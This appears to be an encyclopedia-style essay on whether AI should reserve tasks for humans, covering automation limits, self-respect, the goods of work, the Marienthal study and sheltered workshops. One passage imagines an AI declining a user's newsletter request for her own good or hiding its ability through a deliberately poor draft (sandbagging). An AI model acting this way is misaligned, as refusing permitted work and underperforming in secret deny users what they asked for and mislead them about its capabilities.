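# Should advanced AI deliberately leave tasks for humans to do?

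## What it means to leave a task for humans

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems do a growing share of the work that people once did for one another, such as writing software, translating documents and helping to read medical scans. For most of the history of automation, people kept whatever work machines could not do. When an AI system can do a task as well as a person for no more money, people can either give the task to the machine or keep it because doing it is good for them. The second option recently entered politics. In August 2026, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates proposed that societies set aside some "Human Reserved" jobs, as Axios reported in *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026). The moral question predates AI. Governments have long created work for disabled people and the unemployed, and people have long disagreed about whether such work honours or humiliates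 those who do it.

A reserved task meets three conditions: an available AI system could do it at least as well as a person and at no greater cost, someone keeps the system from doing it, and they do so for the good of the people who do the work instead. Whoever makes that decision is the reserver. For a clear example, suppose a town owns forty thousand old photographs without captions. Software could date and describe them all within a week, for no more than a few residents would earn for the same work. The council hires the residents anyway because it thinks the work will do them good, and their captions are just as accurate.

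In real cases, each condition can fail in ways that are easy to miss. Doing a task "as well" as a person, for example, has to mean more than matching an average score. Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan illustrated this in *What will be left for us to work on?*, his keynote at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul. An AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step jobs on its own, might get 70% of its tasks right. It may succeed every time on seven tasks in ten, in which case a firm can give it those and keep the rest. Or it may have a 30% chance of failing on any task, in which case a firm can hardly give it anything. None of the benchmarks that Narayanan's team examined distinguished between these two agents. If a worker's only rival is the second agent, the worker does not hold a reserved task, regardless of the agent's score.

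The second condition requires a decision. A firm that just hasn't got round to buying the software has not reserved the task for humans. The third condition concerns motives, which can be mixed, and the way to separate them is to imagine the other motives gone. The residents the council hired can recognise faces that the software cannot. If the council would still hire them when the software could recognise every face in town, it was acting for the residents, but if that skill was its only reason, it was buying better captions.

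### Other reasons for a person to do the work

Most of the work that people still do has not been deliberately left to them. A plumber crawls under the floor of an old house because no robot can do the job as well, not because anyone decided that a human should do it. The harder cases are those in which a machine is good enough but a person does the work anyway.

The economist Daniel Susskind asks what paid work would remain if machines could do every economically useful task more productively than people. He finds three limits to automation: general equilibrium limits, preference limits and moral limits.

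General equilibrium limits rest on comparative advantage. Suppose an hour of computing yields either 100 analyses of drug trials or 50 translated letters, while an hour of a person's time yields one analysis or ten letters. The machine is better at both, but it gives up two analyses for each letter it translates, while the person gives up only a tenth of one. As long as computing power is scarce, it is more efficient for the person to translate the letters. The person doesn't get the work as a kindness, and the case also fails the first condition, because machine translation is more expensive once the cost includes the analyses the machine would otherwise have produced. Susskind warns that this reasoning doesn't determine the wage. In some of his models, people crowd into a shrinking set of tasks until their pay falls to nothing. Comparative advantage could therefore leave everyone with work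 but many unable to earn a living, which is one situation in which a reserver might want to step in.

Preference limits come from what buyers want. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and machines now play far better than any human. People still watch people play chess because they want a contest between human minds, which a stronger program cannot supply. Tournament chess is a human-essential task, one in which being done by a person is part of what the recipient receives. Susskind's other examples are hand-made furniture and comfort from someone who feels another's suffering rather than merely detecting it. Leaving these tasks to people is not reservation, because a machine cannot supply the same product. It starts to become reservation as the buyer's concern shifts from the product to the person making it. Someone who would be equally happy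 with a machine-made bowl, but buys a hand-made one so that the potter can keep working, has reserved a very small task.

Moral limits concern tasks that people think a human being ought to perform, such as sentencing a criminal. Susskind reports several grounds for this view: that only people can exercise moral judgment, that only a person can answer for the outcome, and that there is solidarity between the judge and the person judged. All of these grounds keep the task with a person for the sake of the defendant or the public, not for the judge's own fulfilment. This limit therefore also falls outside reservation, though it is the closest of the three, since a reserver also says that a person ought to do the work. But the reserver says so for the worker's sake, and can say it of tasks with no moral content, such as captioning photographs.

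People would still need to answer for decisions even if AI made no mistakes. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) imagines an AI that executes every task perfectly once someone has set the goal. The paper stipulates that this AI still lacks the rightful authority to choose the goal, settle whose interests count or determine who must answer for the result. If a mayor signs a faultless evacuation order that an AI system drafted, the town still needs someone it can hold to account. People should also be able to stop an AI system, which is why an engineer watches the software that balances a power grid, ready to shut it off. The paper declines to defend human involvement for its own sake, and it grants that human judgment can be biased, corrupt or tired. Another reason to leave tasks for humans is to maintain their skills. Airline pilots sometimes fly by hand, for their passengers'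 benefit, so that they can land the aircraft when the autopilot fails.

Opinion research tends not to separate these reasons. *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports on a survey by Simon Friis and James Riley of 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations. Each participant rated a sample of the occupations twice, once for AI as it then was and once for an imagined AI that did the job better and more cheaply. Participants supported automating 30% of the occupations in the first case and 58% in the second. A small group of occupations, including clergy, childcare workers and therapists, remained off-limits however well the AI performed. The second rating comes close to the first condition for a reserved task, so the result shows that much resistance to automation remains even when AI would do the job better. It does not show much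 support for reserving tasks, because someone who thinks that a toddler needs a human carer could give the same answer as someone who wants to save the carer's job.

### Who can reserve a task

A legislature can reserve a task for humans by forbidding machines to do it, and its decision binds everyone. A profession can reserve a task through its rules of practice, and the people who make those rules are often the ones who keep the work. An employer can reserve tasks for its own staff. An AI developer can reserve a task across millions of users at once, by training a system to hold back or by writing the restriction into its terms of use.

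Finally, an AI system itself could reserve tasks for humans. Suppose a retired engineer asks one to write her gardening club's newsletter. It could decline and tell her that she would get more out of writing it herself. It could lay out the pages and check the dates but leave the articles to her. Or it could hide its ability to do the job, either by claiming that it cannot match the club's style or by producing a draft so poor that she starts again. (Researchers call this kind of deliberate underperformance sandbagging.) If the system openly declines all or part of the work, she can argue with it or take the request to a rival product, but if it hides its ability, she does not know that there is a decision to dispute.

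*Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) gives a reason to build AI that leaves some tasks to people. It argues that today's AI systems cater, that is, they satisfy the immediate request, and it predicts that such systems will bring ease and leisure without meaning. It says designers should support the practices through which people come to value things. A developer who accepted this argument might well conclude that the engineer should write her own newsletter.

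Tutoring software is a different case, although it too withholds answers it could give instantly, for the pupil's good. A teacher sets an equation so that the pupil will learn algebra and show evidence of having learned it, not because anyone needs the answer. The software can't achieve either aim by solving the equation for the pupil.

### Whether human work will run out

How often the first condition holds depends on what AI can do. At the end of 2026, the leading systems work as agents for long stretches with little supervision. They often finish software jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day or more, and they have proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics. They are weaker where success is hard to check, such as in picking out which of many research findings matters. They fall well short of the machine in Susskind's thought experiment, which outperforms people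 at everything, but they already satisfy the condition for some tasks, and the number of such tasks is growing. Susskind distrusts any attempt to say where that growth will stop. Economists once held that machines could take over only "routine" work, whose rules people can spell out, so medical diagnosis was supposed to be safe. Machines then learned to diagnose by matching patterns across thousands of images, without following a doctor's rules.

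According to Axios, Gates thinks AI will eventually outperform people across such a wide range of work that retraining displaced workers will not be enough. *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) describes him as warning of a grave threat to jobs.

Narayanan disagrees, as does Sayash Kapoor, his co-author on the essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect human work to change radically but not disappear. They argue that a technology affects the economy in four stages: better methods, products, early adoption, and the slow reorganisation of work around the new tool. Factories took about forty years to reorganise around electricity. In software, Narayanan says, writing and debugging code was only about a third of the job to begin with. AI shrinks that third, while the work of deciding what to build and taking responsibility for what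 is released stays the same or even grows. He compares the shift to the move from rowing boats to large ships, where engines provide the power and the crew steers. His most striking example is translation, where AI came close to human quality nearly a decade ago but the number of human translators has stayed roughly stable.

This is good evidence against the idea that a new model will suddenly put everyone out of work. It is weaker evidence about the longer run, because the record comes from machines that could carry out work but not yet direct it. Narayanan also told his audience that AI was nowhere close to the great leaps of human scientific insight, a claim that is harder to defend after the proofs that followed in the autumn, at least for mathematics. He regards a future in which AI systems own and run companies as dystopian, even if the systems behave well, and calls for policy to prevent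 it. His forecast that work will remain is therefore partly a forecast that people will choose to keep some of it, mostly oversight, for the sake of human control, dignity and democratic government.

The ethical question about reservation is whether, if an AI system could do a task as well and as cheaply as people, it would be right to keep the task for them, for their own sake. Because the question is conditional, it can be addressed before this dispute is settled, and a single such task is enough to raise it. The cases will be scattered and mostly small if Narayanan is right, but they could include much of working life if Gates is.

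### Self-esteem and self-respect

Someone who reserves a task for humans must want to benefit the workers in a way that sending them money would not. Much of the argument on both sides is about how people regard themselves, a phrase that covers two attitudes.

Self-esteem is pride in one's attainments or advantages, whether or not that pride is merited. Self-respect is a sense of one's standing as someone with rights, and it does not depend on achievement. A clerk who loses his job to a program may well lose self-esteem, but he loses self-respect only if he comes to feel that he is no longer entitled to object when others push him around.

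Philosophers have not always distinguished self-respect from self-esteem. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls called "self-respect (or self-esteem)" perhaps the most important of the goods that every rational person wants. Knoll (2017) shows in *The Cardinal Role of Respect and Self-Respect* that Rawls used the words as synonyms, covering both a conviction that one's plan of life is worth carrying out and a confidence that one can carry it out. Michael Walzer objected that the two need separating, and pointed to David Sachs, who had drawn the distinction in a 1981 article. Isserow (2023) regrets that the literature still has no agreed name for either concept.

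Stephen Darwall had drawn a similar distinction in 1977 about respect for other people, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Respect* (2003) describes. Recognition respect means giving proper weight to some fact about a person, above all that they are a person, and limiting one's own conduct accordingly. Everyone is owed it equally. Appraisal respect means thinking highly of someone, and it comes in degrees because people meet the relevant standards to different degrees. Sogani (2025), in *Work, Social Status & Self-Esteem*, extends the distinction to self-respect and applies it to jobs. Recognition self-respect is a secure belief in one's own inviolable dignity, without which it is hard to demand one's rights confidently. Appraisal self-respect is confidence that one has worthwhile aims and talents, and Sogani assumes that most people need some praise from others to sustain it.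 Jobs supply that praise very unevenly. A call-centre agent may never earn the acclaim that a champion athlete gets, however well the agent does the job.

The encyclopedia entry adds that people also judge themselves by their own standards of what is worthy of them, and that this judgment can differ from feeling good about oneself. Someone can be proud of telling jokes well without thinking it makes them a better person. Similarly, someone might enjoy a job reserved for humans and receive compliments for it, yet still consider it beneath them to take a wage for work that a machine was ready to do.

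The residents may take pride in their photograph captions, with some justification, since the captions are accurate. It is less clear whether that pride would survive knowing that software could have done the same, and their neighbours may admire the generous council instead. The job cannot give the residents self-respect, because self-respect never depended on achievement, but the way the council offers the job can injure it. If the council told them that the software had failed, when it had not, it would be treating them as people who cannot bear the truth about their situation. Leaving them the job under that pretence could raise their self-esteem while slighting the standing on which their self-respect rests.

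Holding back a capable machine so that a person can do the work may be a form of respect, or it may be a favour that demeans the person. Philosophers debated a similar question long before today's AI. Arneson (1990) defended a right to state-guaranteed jobs for poor people in lasting unemployment, and faced the objection that able-bodied people who cannot support themselves in the market cannot keep their self-respect or self-esteem either. People who want to reserve tasks for humans face the same objection. They can also be accused of paternalism, which means putting one's own judgment in place of another person's, for that person's good, on a matter that is theirs to decide. They can reply that people want to be of use, and that a society that takes people seriously will give them the chance.

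## What people may lose when their work is not needed

The strongest case for reserving tasks for humans concerns what a job provides besides a wage, because a government can replace the wages of workers who lose their jobs to machines.

### What a job provides besides pay

In *The goods of work (other than money!)*, the philosophers Gheaus and Herzog name four goods besides money that people can get from work. Excellence means becoming good at something, or using a skill to make something good. Social contribution means doing something useful for one's society. Community is the experience of doing things with others on relatively free and equal terms. Social recognition is the regard of other people, which often comes from achievement, contribution or a high salary.

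A job can supply one of these goods without the others. A lonely gravedigger can see that people need her work, though it gives her no company, recognition or sense of mastery. Some people in finance before the 2008 crash had skill, colleagues and standing, but did work that was useless or harmful. Workers who make cheap ornaments may enjoy one another's company while producing something trivial. Someone who wants to protect work for people's sake therefore has to say which of these goods they are trying to protect.

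Gheaus and Herzog think that justice covers access to these goods, because many people regard them as irreplaceable parts of a good life and because money cannot buy them. An employer can pay to replace clothes that a job ruins, but nobody can sell a worker a skill that she never had the chance to learn. Their argument also depends on the fact that most people have to work for a living, and work takes up so much of the week that they have few chances to find these goods elsewhere. Widespread automation could bring about far shorter working hours and a basic income, which is a regular payment to everyone with no conditions attached. Gheaus and Herzog accept that either change would make the case for securing these goods inside jobs much weaker.

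### The unemployed of Marienthal

The best-known evidence on what people do with sudden free time comes from Marienthal, an Austrian village that grew up around a textile mill. The mill closed department by department between July 1929 and February 1930. About half of the workers were unemployed and about three-quarters of the families felt the effects, according to the University of Graz's *The Marienthal Study*. Otto Bauer, who led Austria's Social Democrats, suggested studying the village to find out whether long unemployment made people apathetic or revolutionary, as Marcus recounts in *Austria*.

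In *Marienthal* (1933), Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel describe how their team studied the village. No researcher was to be there only as an observer, so the team handed out about two hundred pieces of clothing, ran a free clinic on Saturdays and taught courses, and took notes throughout. Eighty villagers wrote down how they had spent a day, forty families recorded their meals for a week, and the library supplied its lending figures.

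The team found that the villagers had become resigned rather than rebellious. Daniel Susskind (2023) reports in *Work and meaning in the age of AI* that they borrowed fewer library books, dropped out of political parties, stopped going to cultural events and showed more ill will towards one another. Men without work, whose free time the researchers called a "tragic gift", walked more slowly in the street and stopped more often.

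Marie Jahoda later turned these observations into a theory, which *Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health* (Paul, Scholl and colleagues, 2023) explains and tests. The manifest function of a job, the one people mention when asked why they work, is income. Jahoda added five latent functions, which are unintended benefits. A job gives people a structure for the day and week, regular contact with people outside the family, a sense of collective purpose, and status. It also makes them active, because other people set them goals. Jahoda thought that each function met a deep psychological need. She accepted that hobbies and volunteering could meet some of these needs, but thought that they seldom fully replaced employment.

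Marienthal cannot show whether the villagers suffered from the lack of work or the lack of money, because they had lost both. The researchers also noticed a connection between a family's income and its ability to withstand unemployment. Later studies have tried to separate the two losses. Susskind reports that unemployment substantially lowers well-being even after researchers allow for the lost income, which suggests that jobs supply something besides income. He also warns that many studies of work and meaning use unrepresentative samples or read too much into simple correlations.

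### The need to be needed

Contribution appears on both lists, as "social contribution" and as "collective purpose". Kimberley Brownlee (2020), in *Being Sure of Each Other*, gives it a much larger role. She counts the means to contribute to other people's survival and well-being among a person's basic social needs, along with social abilities, opportunities and lasting connections. In a panel discussion of the same title, edited by Cornelissen (2021), she described human beings as "people who need to be needed". Brownlee thinks that the helper gets something just as important as the person being helped does, though discussions of help usually focus on the latter. She observes that lonely people often feel that nobody needs them. One of her examples is an older person who gets home care from someone different every week. The care may be good, but the person never knows a carer well enough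 to ask how her daughter is.

Brownlee argues that this need grounds a right. On her general view of rights, someone has a right when they have an interest strong enough to give other people duties, and she holds that the interest in being needed is strong enough. The right is to the means and opportunity to *try* to support other people, so nobody has to provide the person with a friend to support. In *The Lonely Heart Breaks* (2016), Brownlee calls violations of this right "social contribution injustice", which can mean denying someone adequate scope to contribute or failing to take them seriously as a contributor.

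Several philosophers have resisted this step. Martin O'Neill, who spoke on the same panel, wondered whether some of Brownlee's claims were about human rights or just about better and worse ways to arrange a society. Valentini (2016), in *What's wrong with being lonely?*, argues that people have a right to meaningful relationships only in a narrow set of cases. Collins, in a review of *Being Sure of Each Other*, objects that a right is incomplete until someone specifies the duties that go with it, and adds that ensuring people have social connections could be criticized as paternalistic.

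Reserving work for people can be justified without claiming that they have a right to it. A council that hires residents to caption its old photographs, for example, may have a good reason to do so even if it doesn't owe them the job. It is unclear whether Brownlee's argument supports reserving jobs at all, because she is mainly concerned with support for particular people and small kindnesses between strangers, rather than with useful labour in general. She also accepts that for some people, being unneeded is a misfortune rather than an injustice. If machines met everyone's material needs, nobody would have stopped the residents from trying to help, but there would be less for them to help with. Her account doesn't clearly settle whether that would be an injustice or a misfortune.

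### The argument for keeping some work

The case for reserving tasks puts these ideas together:

1. The goods that work provides besides money matter greatly.
2. Many people get these goods only through work.
3. Full automation would remove that work.
4. Income alone does not replace the goods.

Therefore, there is reason to keep some work for people, even where machines could do it as well and as cheaply.

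Other reasons could outweigh this one. Narayanan would deny that full automation is coming, but the argument also applies on a smaller scale, wherever a machine takes over the only work a group of people can get.

Not everyone gets these goods from work. Susskind cites surveys in which almost 40% of people in the UK thought their work made no meaningful contribution to the world. In another survey, covering seventeen advanced economies, only a quarter of adults mentioned their occupation or career when asked what gave their lives meaning. Reserving an arbitrary job for a person might therefore preserve little besides the wage.

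### Whether people could find these goods elsewhere

Althorpe and Finneron-Burns, in *Productive Justice in the 'Post-Work Future'*, challenge the idea that these goods are tied to work. They imagine a future in which machines do most work, paid and unpaid, and everyone receives something like a basic income. They list five benefits of work: income, excellence, community, meaningfulness and social contribution. They argue that the first four come from work only because people spend so much of their lives working. Even if robots supplied all the sport people watch, an athlete could still develop her abilities to the full. People could find community among friends, in religious organisations or with fellow hobbyists, and meaning in politics, art or faith.

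If this is right, the claim that income does not replace the goods of work is true but misleading. Nobody can buy the ability to play the cello, for example, but someone with an income and no job has time to practise.

Retired people offer a rough test, because many have a pension, plenty of time and a respectable reason for not working. Paul and colleagues combined many earlier studies to see whether only the unemployed lack Jahoda's latent functions, perhaps because of stigma, or whether other people without jobs lack them too. Retired people were almost as deprived of these functions as the unemployed, though not as deprived of income. Students were closer to people with jobs.

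This counts against the hope that people with money and free time will easily find the goods of work for themselves, but less than it might seem to. Retired people are older, and poor health can keep them from being active however much time they have. They also live in a society that organises its week around jobs, so a seventy-year-old who wants company on a Tuesday morning may find that her younger friends are at work. In the world that Althorpe and Finneron-Burns imagine, those friends would be free. A shortage of latent functions is also not the same as misery, since latent functions and income together explained 19% of the variation in people's mental health.

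Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, thinks that pointing to other sources of meaning misses much of the loss. He is answering writers such as John Danaher, who expects leisure to supply what work does now, and Cordasco and Véliz, who suggest civic affairs and games as sources of pride. Scripter argues that what gives a person's life meaning grows out of their history. For example, a translator who has spent thirty years learning to hear the difference between near-synonyms could take up pottery and enjoy it, but it would not make up for what she had lost. Scripter is writing about a period of transition, when some people have lost their occupations and many others still have theirs. His argument gives more reason to reserve jobs for people in mid-career than to keep the same jobs open for children who have not yet built their lives around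 them.

### Why contribution is different

Althorpe and Finneron-Burns define work as activity that meets other people's needs, whether or not anyone pays for it. Raising a child and volunteering are work, but going for a jog is not. Because this definition includes all social contribution, they do not think people could find it outside work. If machines take over most work in this sense, people will lose most of their opportunities to contribute.

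They consider the reply that people would still do one another good, for instance by taking a depressed friend out for a round of golf. They answer that work contributes to society at large, including people the worker has no connection with, and golf with a friend does not. A game of "housebuilding" would not contribute either, because anyone who needed a roof would get the robots to make one.

Danaher defines work as the performance of a skill for economic reward, so he can say that people will go on contributing through voluntary activities after machines have taken the paid jobs. But a volunteer who sorts tins at a food bank is useful because the tins need sorting. If a machine sorts them, she is no more needed than a warehouse worker whose job has been automated. Her example shows that people can contribute without pay, but not that their contributions would still be needed once machines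 could do the same tasks.

Althorpe and Finneron-Burns find that automation would largely remove the benefit of contributing through work, but they doubt that this loss would matter. They argue that contribution is important now because people depend on one another's work and see themselves as doing their part in a shared system. If machines did most of the work, society would no longer be such a system, and people would have less reason to base their sense of worth on what they contributed. They warn against imposing today's values on people who will live in a very different world.

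That reply works well if people wish to be useful because of how society is organized now. Attitudes to work can change. Susskind mentions a law in ancient Thebes that barred people from office unless they had stayed out of trade for ten years. But Jahoda and Brownlee believe that the need to be useful goes deeper than custom. If they are right, the need could outlast the conditions in which it helped people, much as people in cities still fear snakes, and leaving it unmet would be a real loss. We can't tell from present evidence which view is right, because most of it comes from societies in which adults expect to work.

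Carers have the least to fear. Althorpe and Finneron-Burns expect machines to do much of the physical work of care, such as changing nappies and preparing meals, but they think children and old people will still need someone who feels for them. They also think the physical and emotional sides of care are hard to separate, because a parent who drives a child to baseball practice also talks with the child on the way. Paul and colleagues found no significant difference in latent functions between homemakers and people with jobs, although the results favoured jobholders. This weakly supports the idea that having people depend on you can provide some of the benefits of a job, since a non-significant difference doesn't show that the two groups are equally well off.

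Althorpe and Finneron-Burns cite research in which stay-at-home fathers did 19 hours of childcare a week, while their partners, who earned the family's entire income, did 21. They blame entrenched gender norms, and argue that a post-work society would have to divide care deliberately or women would end up doing most of it. If everyone badly needed to be needed, one would also expect people with free time to compete for care work, so the figures suggest that this need is weaker, or less evenly spread, than Brownlee's account implies. In *Good Work* (2023), Jens Tyssedal takes a more limited view, that the goods of work mostly matter to people who want part of their lives to be about the good of others. On that view, reserving tasks for humans would benefit those people much more than everyone else.

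### Which goods require someone to depend on you

Most of the goods on these lists require only something to do and people to do it with. Gheaus and Herzog define excellence in terms of the relation between a person and what they do, so a cellist can achieve it even if nobody needs another recital. A choir that rehearses every Tuesday provides activity, company, a shared project and a fixed point in the week. In Marienthal, about fifty women attended the researchers' course in pattern design, which was so popular that the team extended it. Jahoda and colleagues thought it satisfied a desire for activity common to all the unemployed. Recognition depends on what other people admire, and they often admire things they don't need, such as a fast hundred metres.

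Contribution requires someone to depend on you, but they may depend on you in particular or only on what you produce. Coverdale (2022), in *Social connection, interdependence, and being sure of ourselves*, recalls Mats Steen, a Norwegian man with muscular dystrophy who spent much of his time playing the online game World of Warcraft. Players form guilds to take on tasks that none of them could complete alone. Steen's parents were sad that he spent so much time alone in his room. After he died, condolences arrived from across Europe, and players from four other countries came to his funeral in Oslo. The friendships were real even though the guild's tasks were invented, and a program that played his character better could not have replaced him as a friend. Automation poses little threat to this way of being needed, which is close to what Brownlee mainly has in mind.

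When people depend only on the product of someone's work, a capable machine can end that dependence. Suppose a town council has residents caption photographs that software could caption. The council can easily give them a routine, some company and a skill to practise, though a local history club might do this just as well without anyone holding back the software. But if the council wants the town to *need* the residents, it has to contrive the need. The town does want captions, but it has to rely on the residents for them only because the council ruled out the software, and a resident who knows this may wonder whether she is contributing anything.

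## Sheltered employment and the objections to it

People were artificially creating a need for human work long before AI. In 1840 the Perkins Institute for the Blind in Massachusetts created jobs for blind people and shielded those jobs from competition so that they would last. Workplaces like this became known as sheltered workshops, and sheltered employment now means work for disabled people in separate, subsidised settings, often for less than the minimum wage. In *Segregated & Exploited* (2011), the National Disability Rights Network acknowledges that the idea was advanced for its time but argues that the workshops should close. Workshops protect disabled people from competition with faster workers, much as reserving tasks for humans would protect them from competition with machines, so the case for closing workshops may also count against reserving tasks.

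### How a workshop operates

A worker named Castellanos assembled hundreds of small packages from nine until three each day for a Danish hearing aid maker. She earned about $4.50 a day, or 85 cents an hour, in a state with a $15 minimum wage, according to the Bend Bulletin's *Why some U.S. disabled workers are making less than a dollar an hour*. This was legal under Section 14(c) of the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938, which lets employers with a special certificate pay less than the federal minimum, now $7.25, to people whose disability makes them less productive at the job.

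The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Subminimum Wage Program* (2023) that 93% of the certificate holders in 2019 were community rehabilitation programmes, which provide care and training as well as jobs. GAO surveyed a representative sample of these programmes and estimated that 90% of their subminimum-wage workers had an intellectual or developmental disability. About a quarter were 55 or older. Almost all worked part-time, a third of them for ten hours a week or less. Their work included shredding books for a state government, assembling circuit parts for aircraft, bagging clay powder for face masks and sticking labels on paint cans.

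Most of the lowest-paid workers earn a piece rate, a fixed sum for each unit they finish. To set it, the employer first finds the prevailing wage, which is what experienced workers without disabilities earn for the same work nearby. The Department of Labor's *Fact Sheet #39D* (2008) gives the example of an assembly job with a prevailing wage of $8.00 an hour. The employer times three experienced workers without disabilities for 25 minutes, and they finish 40 units on average. Doubling this gives a standard of 80 units an hour, which leaves ten minutes of each hour for rest and delays. Dividing $8.00 by 80 gives a rate of ten cents a unit. A disabled worker who finishes 24 units in an hour earns $2.40, and one who finishes 80 earns the full $8.00.

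Under this formula everyone gets the same pay for the same output, and most earn little. Between 2019 and 2021 the average was $4.15 an hour. Just over half of the workers earned less than $3.50, although 14% earned at least the federal minimum, often in jobs outside the workshop with a job coach.

Sheltered workshops get much of their income from public money. According to an earlier GAO study cited in the network's report, state and county agencies supplied 46% of workshops' income, production contracts 35% and retail sales 9%. Much of the public money pays for services that come with the job, such as transport, housing and lessons in daily living.

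Workshops often describe themselves as training for ordinary employment, but few people leave them for it. GAO estimated that in August 2021, 12% of the workers did some work at ordinary wages alongside people without disabilities. Of those, 17%, or about 2% of all the workers, had left subminimum-wage work completely. The pandemic had reduced the number of people moving into ordinary jobs at more than half of the programmes.

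### What critics object to

*General comment No. 8* (2022), by the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, contains the fullest statement in international law of the case against workshops. The committee interprets the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which the United States has signed but not ratified. Article 27 of the convention recognises a right to earn a living by freely chosen work in a labour market open to disabled people. The committee concludes that segregated employment is inconsistent with this right, and that a government cannot count its workshops as a step towards fulfilling it.

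On this view, segregation would be wrong even in a warm, friendly and well-paid workshop, because it shuts people out of places where everyone else works. The committee makes an exception for businesses that disabled people run themselves, including ones they own jointly, if conditions are as good as other workers get. So it objects to other people deciding that disabled people belong apart, not to disabled people working together. The network also argues that segregation damages social skills, but its evidence for this is thinner. It relies on a study of a residential institution in New Jersey, in which the skills of people who left improved while the skills of those who stayed declined, and it reasons by analogy from living in an institution to working in a workshop.

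Pay below the minimum wage is a separate wrong, and the committee says disability can never justify it. A time study measures a person at a particular task in a particular room, which weakens the defence that a worker on a piece rate who makes fewer units has earned less. The network describes Andy, an autistic man who taught himself five languages and builds computers as a hobby. He spent more than fifteen years shredding paper in a workshop that had become a cold, dusty, deafening warehouse, and by the end he would work only in a corner, in a parka, mask and earplugs. Paying him a piece rate would mean attributing his slowness there to him rather than to the task or the room.

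Employers can also miscalculate wages, or cheat. At Henry's Turkey Service in Iowa, men with intellectual disabilities took home an average of 41 cents an hour for the same work that earned colleagues $9 to $12. That was an extreme case, but GAO reports that most of the Labor Department's investigations of certificate holders found violations, and that workers were owed $15 million in unpaid wages. In 2020, the US Commission on Civil Rights called the system "rife with abuse", according to *Some disabled workers in the US make pennies per hour. It's legal* (Anchorage Daily News, 2024).

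Some of the work produces nothing that anybody wants. Inspectors from a disability rights group in Oregon met a man named Barry whose daily task was to move rocks from one box to another and count them. When contracts run short, workers may practise assembling things that a supervisor or another worker then takes apart. The UN committee warns against "fake" employment, in which employers hire disabled people but give them no meaningful work. This objection is to make-work, work created mainly so that someone has work, so it doesn't apply to Castellanos, whose packages a manufacturer was waiting for.

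Low expectations do harm because they are self-confirming. Staff see that someone works slowly in the workshop, judge that he is not ready for a job, and keep him there, so nobody ever sees him do one. The workshop itself may be slowing him down, whereas an ordinary employer would have a legal duty to adapt the job to him. Nancy Ward, who has a cognitive disability, was already doing much of her supervisor's job when the supervisor resigned and urged her to apply for it. The office refused to take an application from a "sheltered employee", then asked her a few weeks later to train the new supervisor. She left and found work at a nursing home.

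Even a worker whom everyone believes in may be unable to leave a sheltered workshop. Sorting and heat-sealing packets by hand prepares people poorly for modern factories. Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, pays for "pre-vocational" training, and the network complains that it will do so for decades without asking why no vocation has followed. A woman in North Dakota who had been in a workshop for sixteen years wanted to know how long she had to train before she could graduate. The risk of losing benefits also holds people back. One employer told GAO that its workers could not work more than a few hours a week without risking the Medicaid cover that paid for their medicines and group homes.

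Managers also have financial reasons to keep people. A workshop with contracts to fill needs its quickest workers, who are the most likely to succeed elsewhere. It also receives public money for the people who attend. When Indiana planned to cut one payment from $4.00 to $3.69 per person per hour, a workshop in Evansville warned of devastating consequences, though the cut would have cost it $50,000 out of an annual income of more than $11 million. Managers may sincerely believe that people are better off inside, but that belief is easy to hold when the budget depends on it. Ohio spent about $175 million on segregated work in 2011 and $5 million on jobs in the community, according to Disability Scoop's *Most Federal Dollars Go To Sheltered Workshops*.

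### Jobs with support

The main alternative is supported employment, which helps a disabled person get and keep an ordinary job. A job coach might learn the job alongside the worker, sort out the bus route, and return when something changes.

The best-known European test is the EQOLISE trial, which Tom Burns and colleagues published in 2007. They randomly assigned 312 people with severe mental illness at six centres to either supported employment or the usual local rehabilitation service. Supported employment helped people look for an ordinary job straight away and kept supporting them once they had one, while the usual service trained people before placing them. Over eighteen months, 55% of the people in supported employment worked for at least a day, compared with 28% of the others, and far fewer of them dropped out.

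A single day is a low threshold, and everyone in the trial had said they wanted a job. Their disabilities also differed from those of most workshop workers in the United States. The trial is good evidence against the assumption behind much workshop training that people need long preparation before an ordinary job. It can't show how many people with severe intellectual disabilities could move into ordinary jobs.

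Many people in sheltered workshops would like to try a job outside. In a 2007 study, Alberto Migliore and colleagues interviewed 210 adults with intellectual disabilities in nineteen workshops, along with relatives and staff. About three-quarters of the workers and two-thirds of the families favoured outside work or would at least consider it, and severely disabled workers were no less interested than the rest. Because those figures include people who said "maybe", they are better evidence of openness to leaving than of unhappiness with the workshop.

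The network cites research on 291 people whose average pay rose from $2.30 to $5.75 an hour when they moved from workshops to supported jobs. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of supported employment, because people who leave workshops are probably more employable than those who stay.

### What happened when workshops closed

Vermont was the first state to end sheltered workshops. It committed to individual, community-based services in 1996, stopped funding new workshops in 2000 and closed the last one in 2002, working with the University of Vermont to move people into ordinary jobs. Since 2015, a number of other states have banned subminimum wages, which has let economists measure the effects of the bans.

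*The labor market effects of subminimum wage elimination* (Yin, Seo and Vu, 2026) compared fifteen of those states, before and after their bans, with states that had not changed their laws. Within two years, about 2,000 fewer people per state were working under certificates, but neither the share of disabled people in work nor their hours fell significantly. Yin told Disability Scoop that workers "do not disappear from the labor force" (*These Places Banned Subminimum Wage. Here's What Happened to Workers with Disabilities*, 2026).

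The data don't quite support that conclusion. In a state with 400,000 disabled adults, 2,000 sheltered workers are half of one per cent, so all of them could lose their jobs and the state's employment rate would barely change. Yin and colleagues give the group's small size as one reason they found no effect. In the same interview, Yin accepted that the average may combine two groups, one finding ordinary jobs and another, with the most severe disabilities and the least experience outside sheltered work, leaving work altogether. She said people were more likely to move into ordinary jobs in states that had paid for job coaching and similar help.

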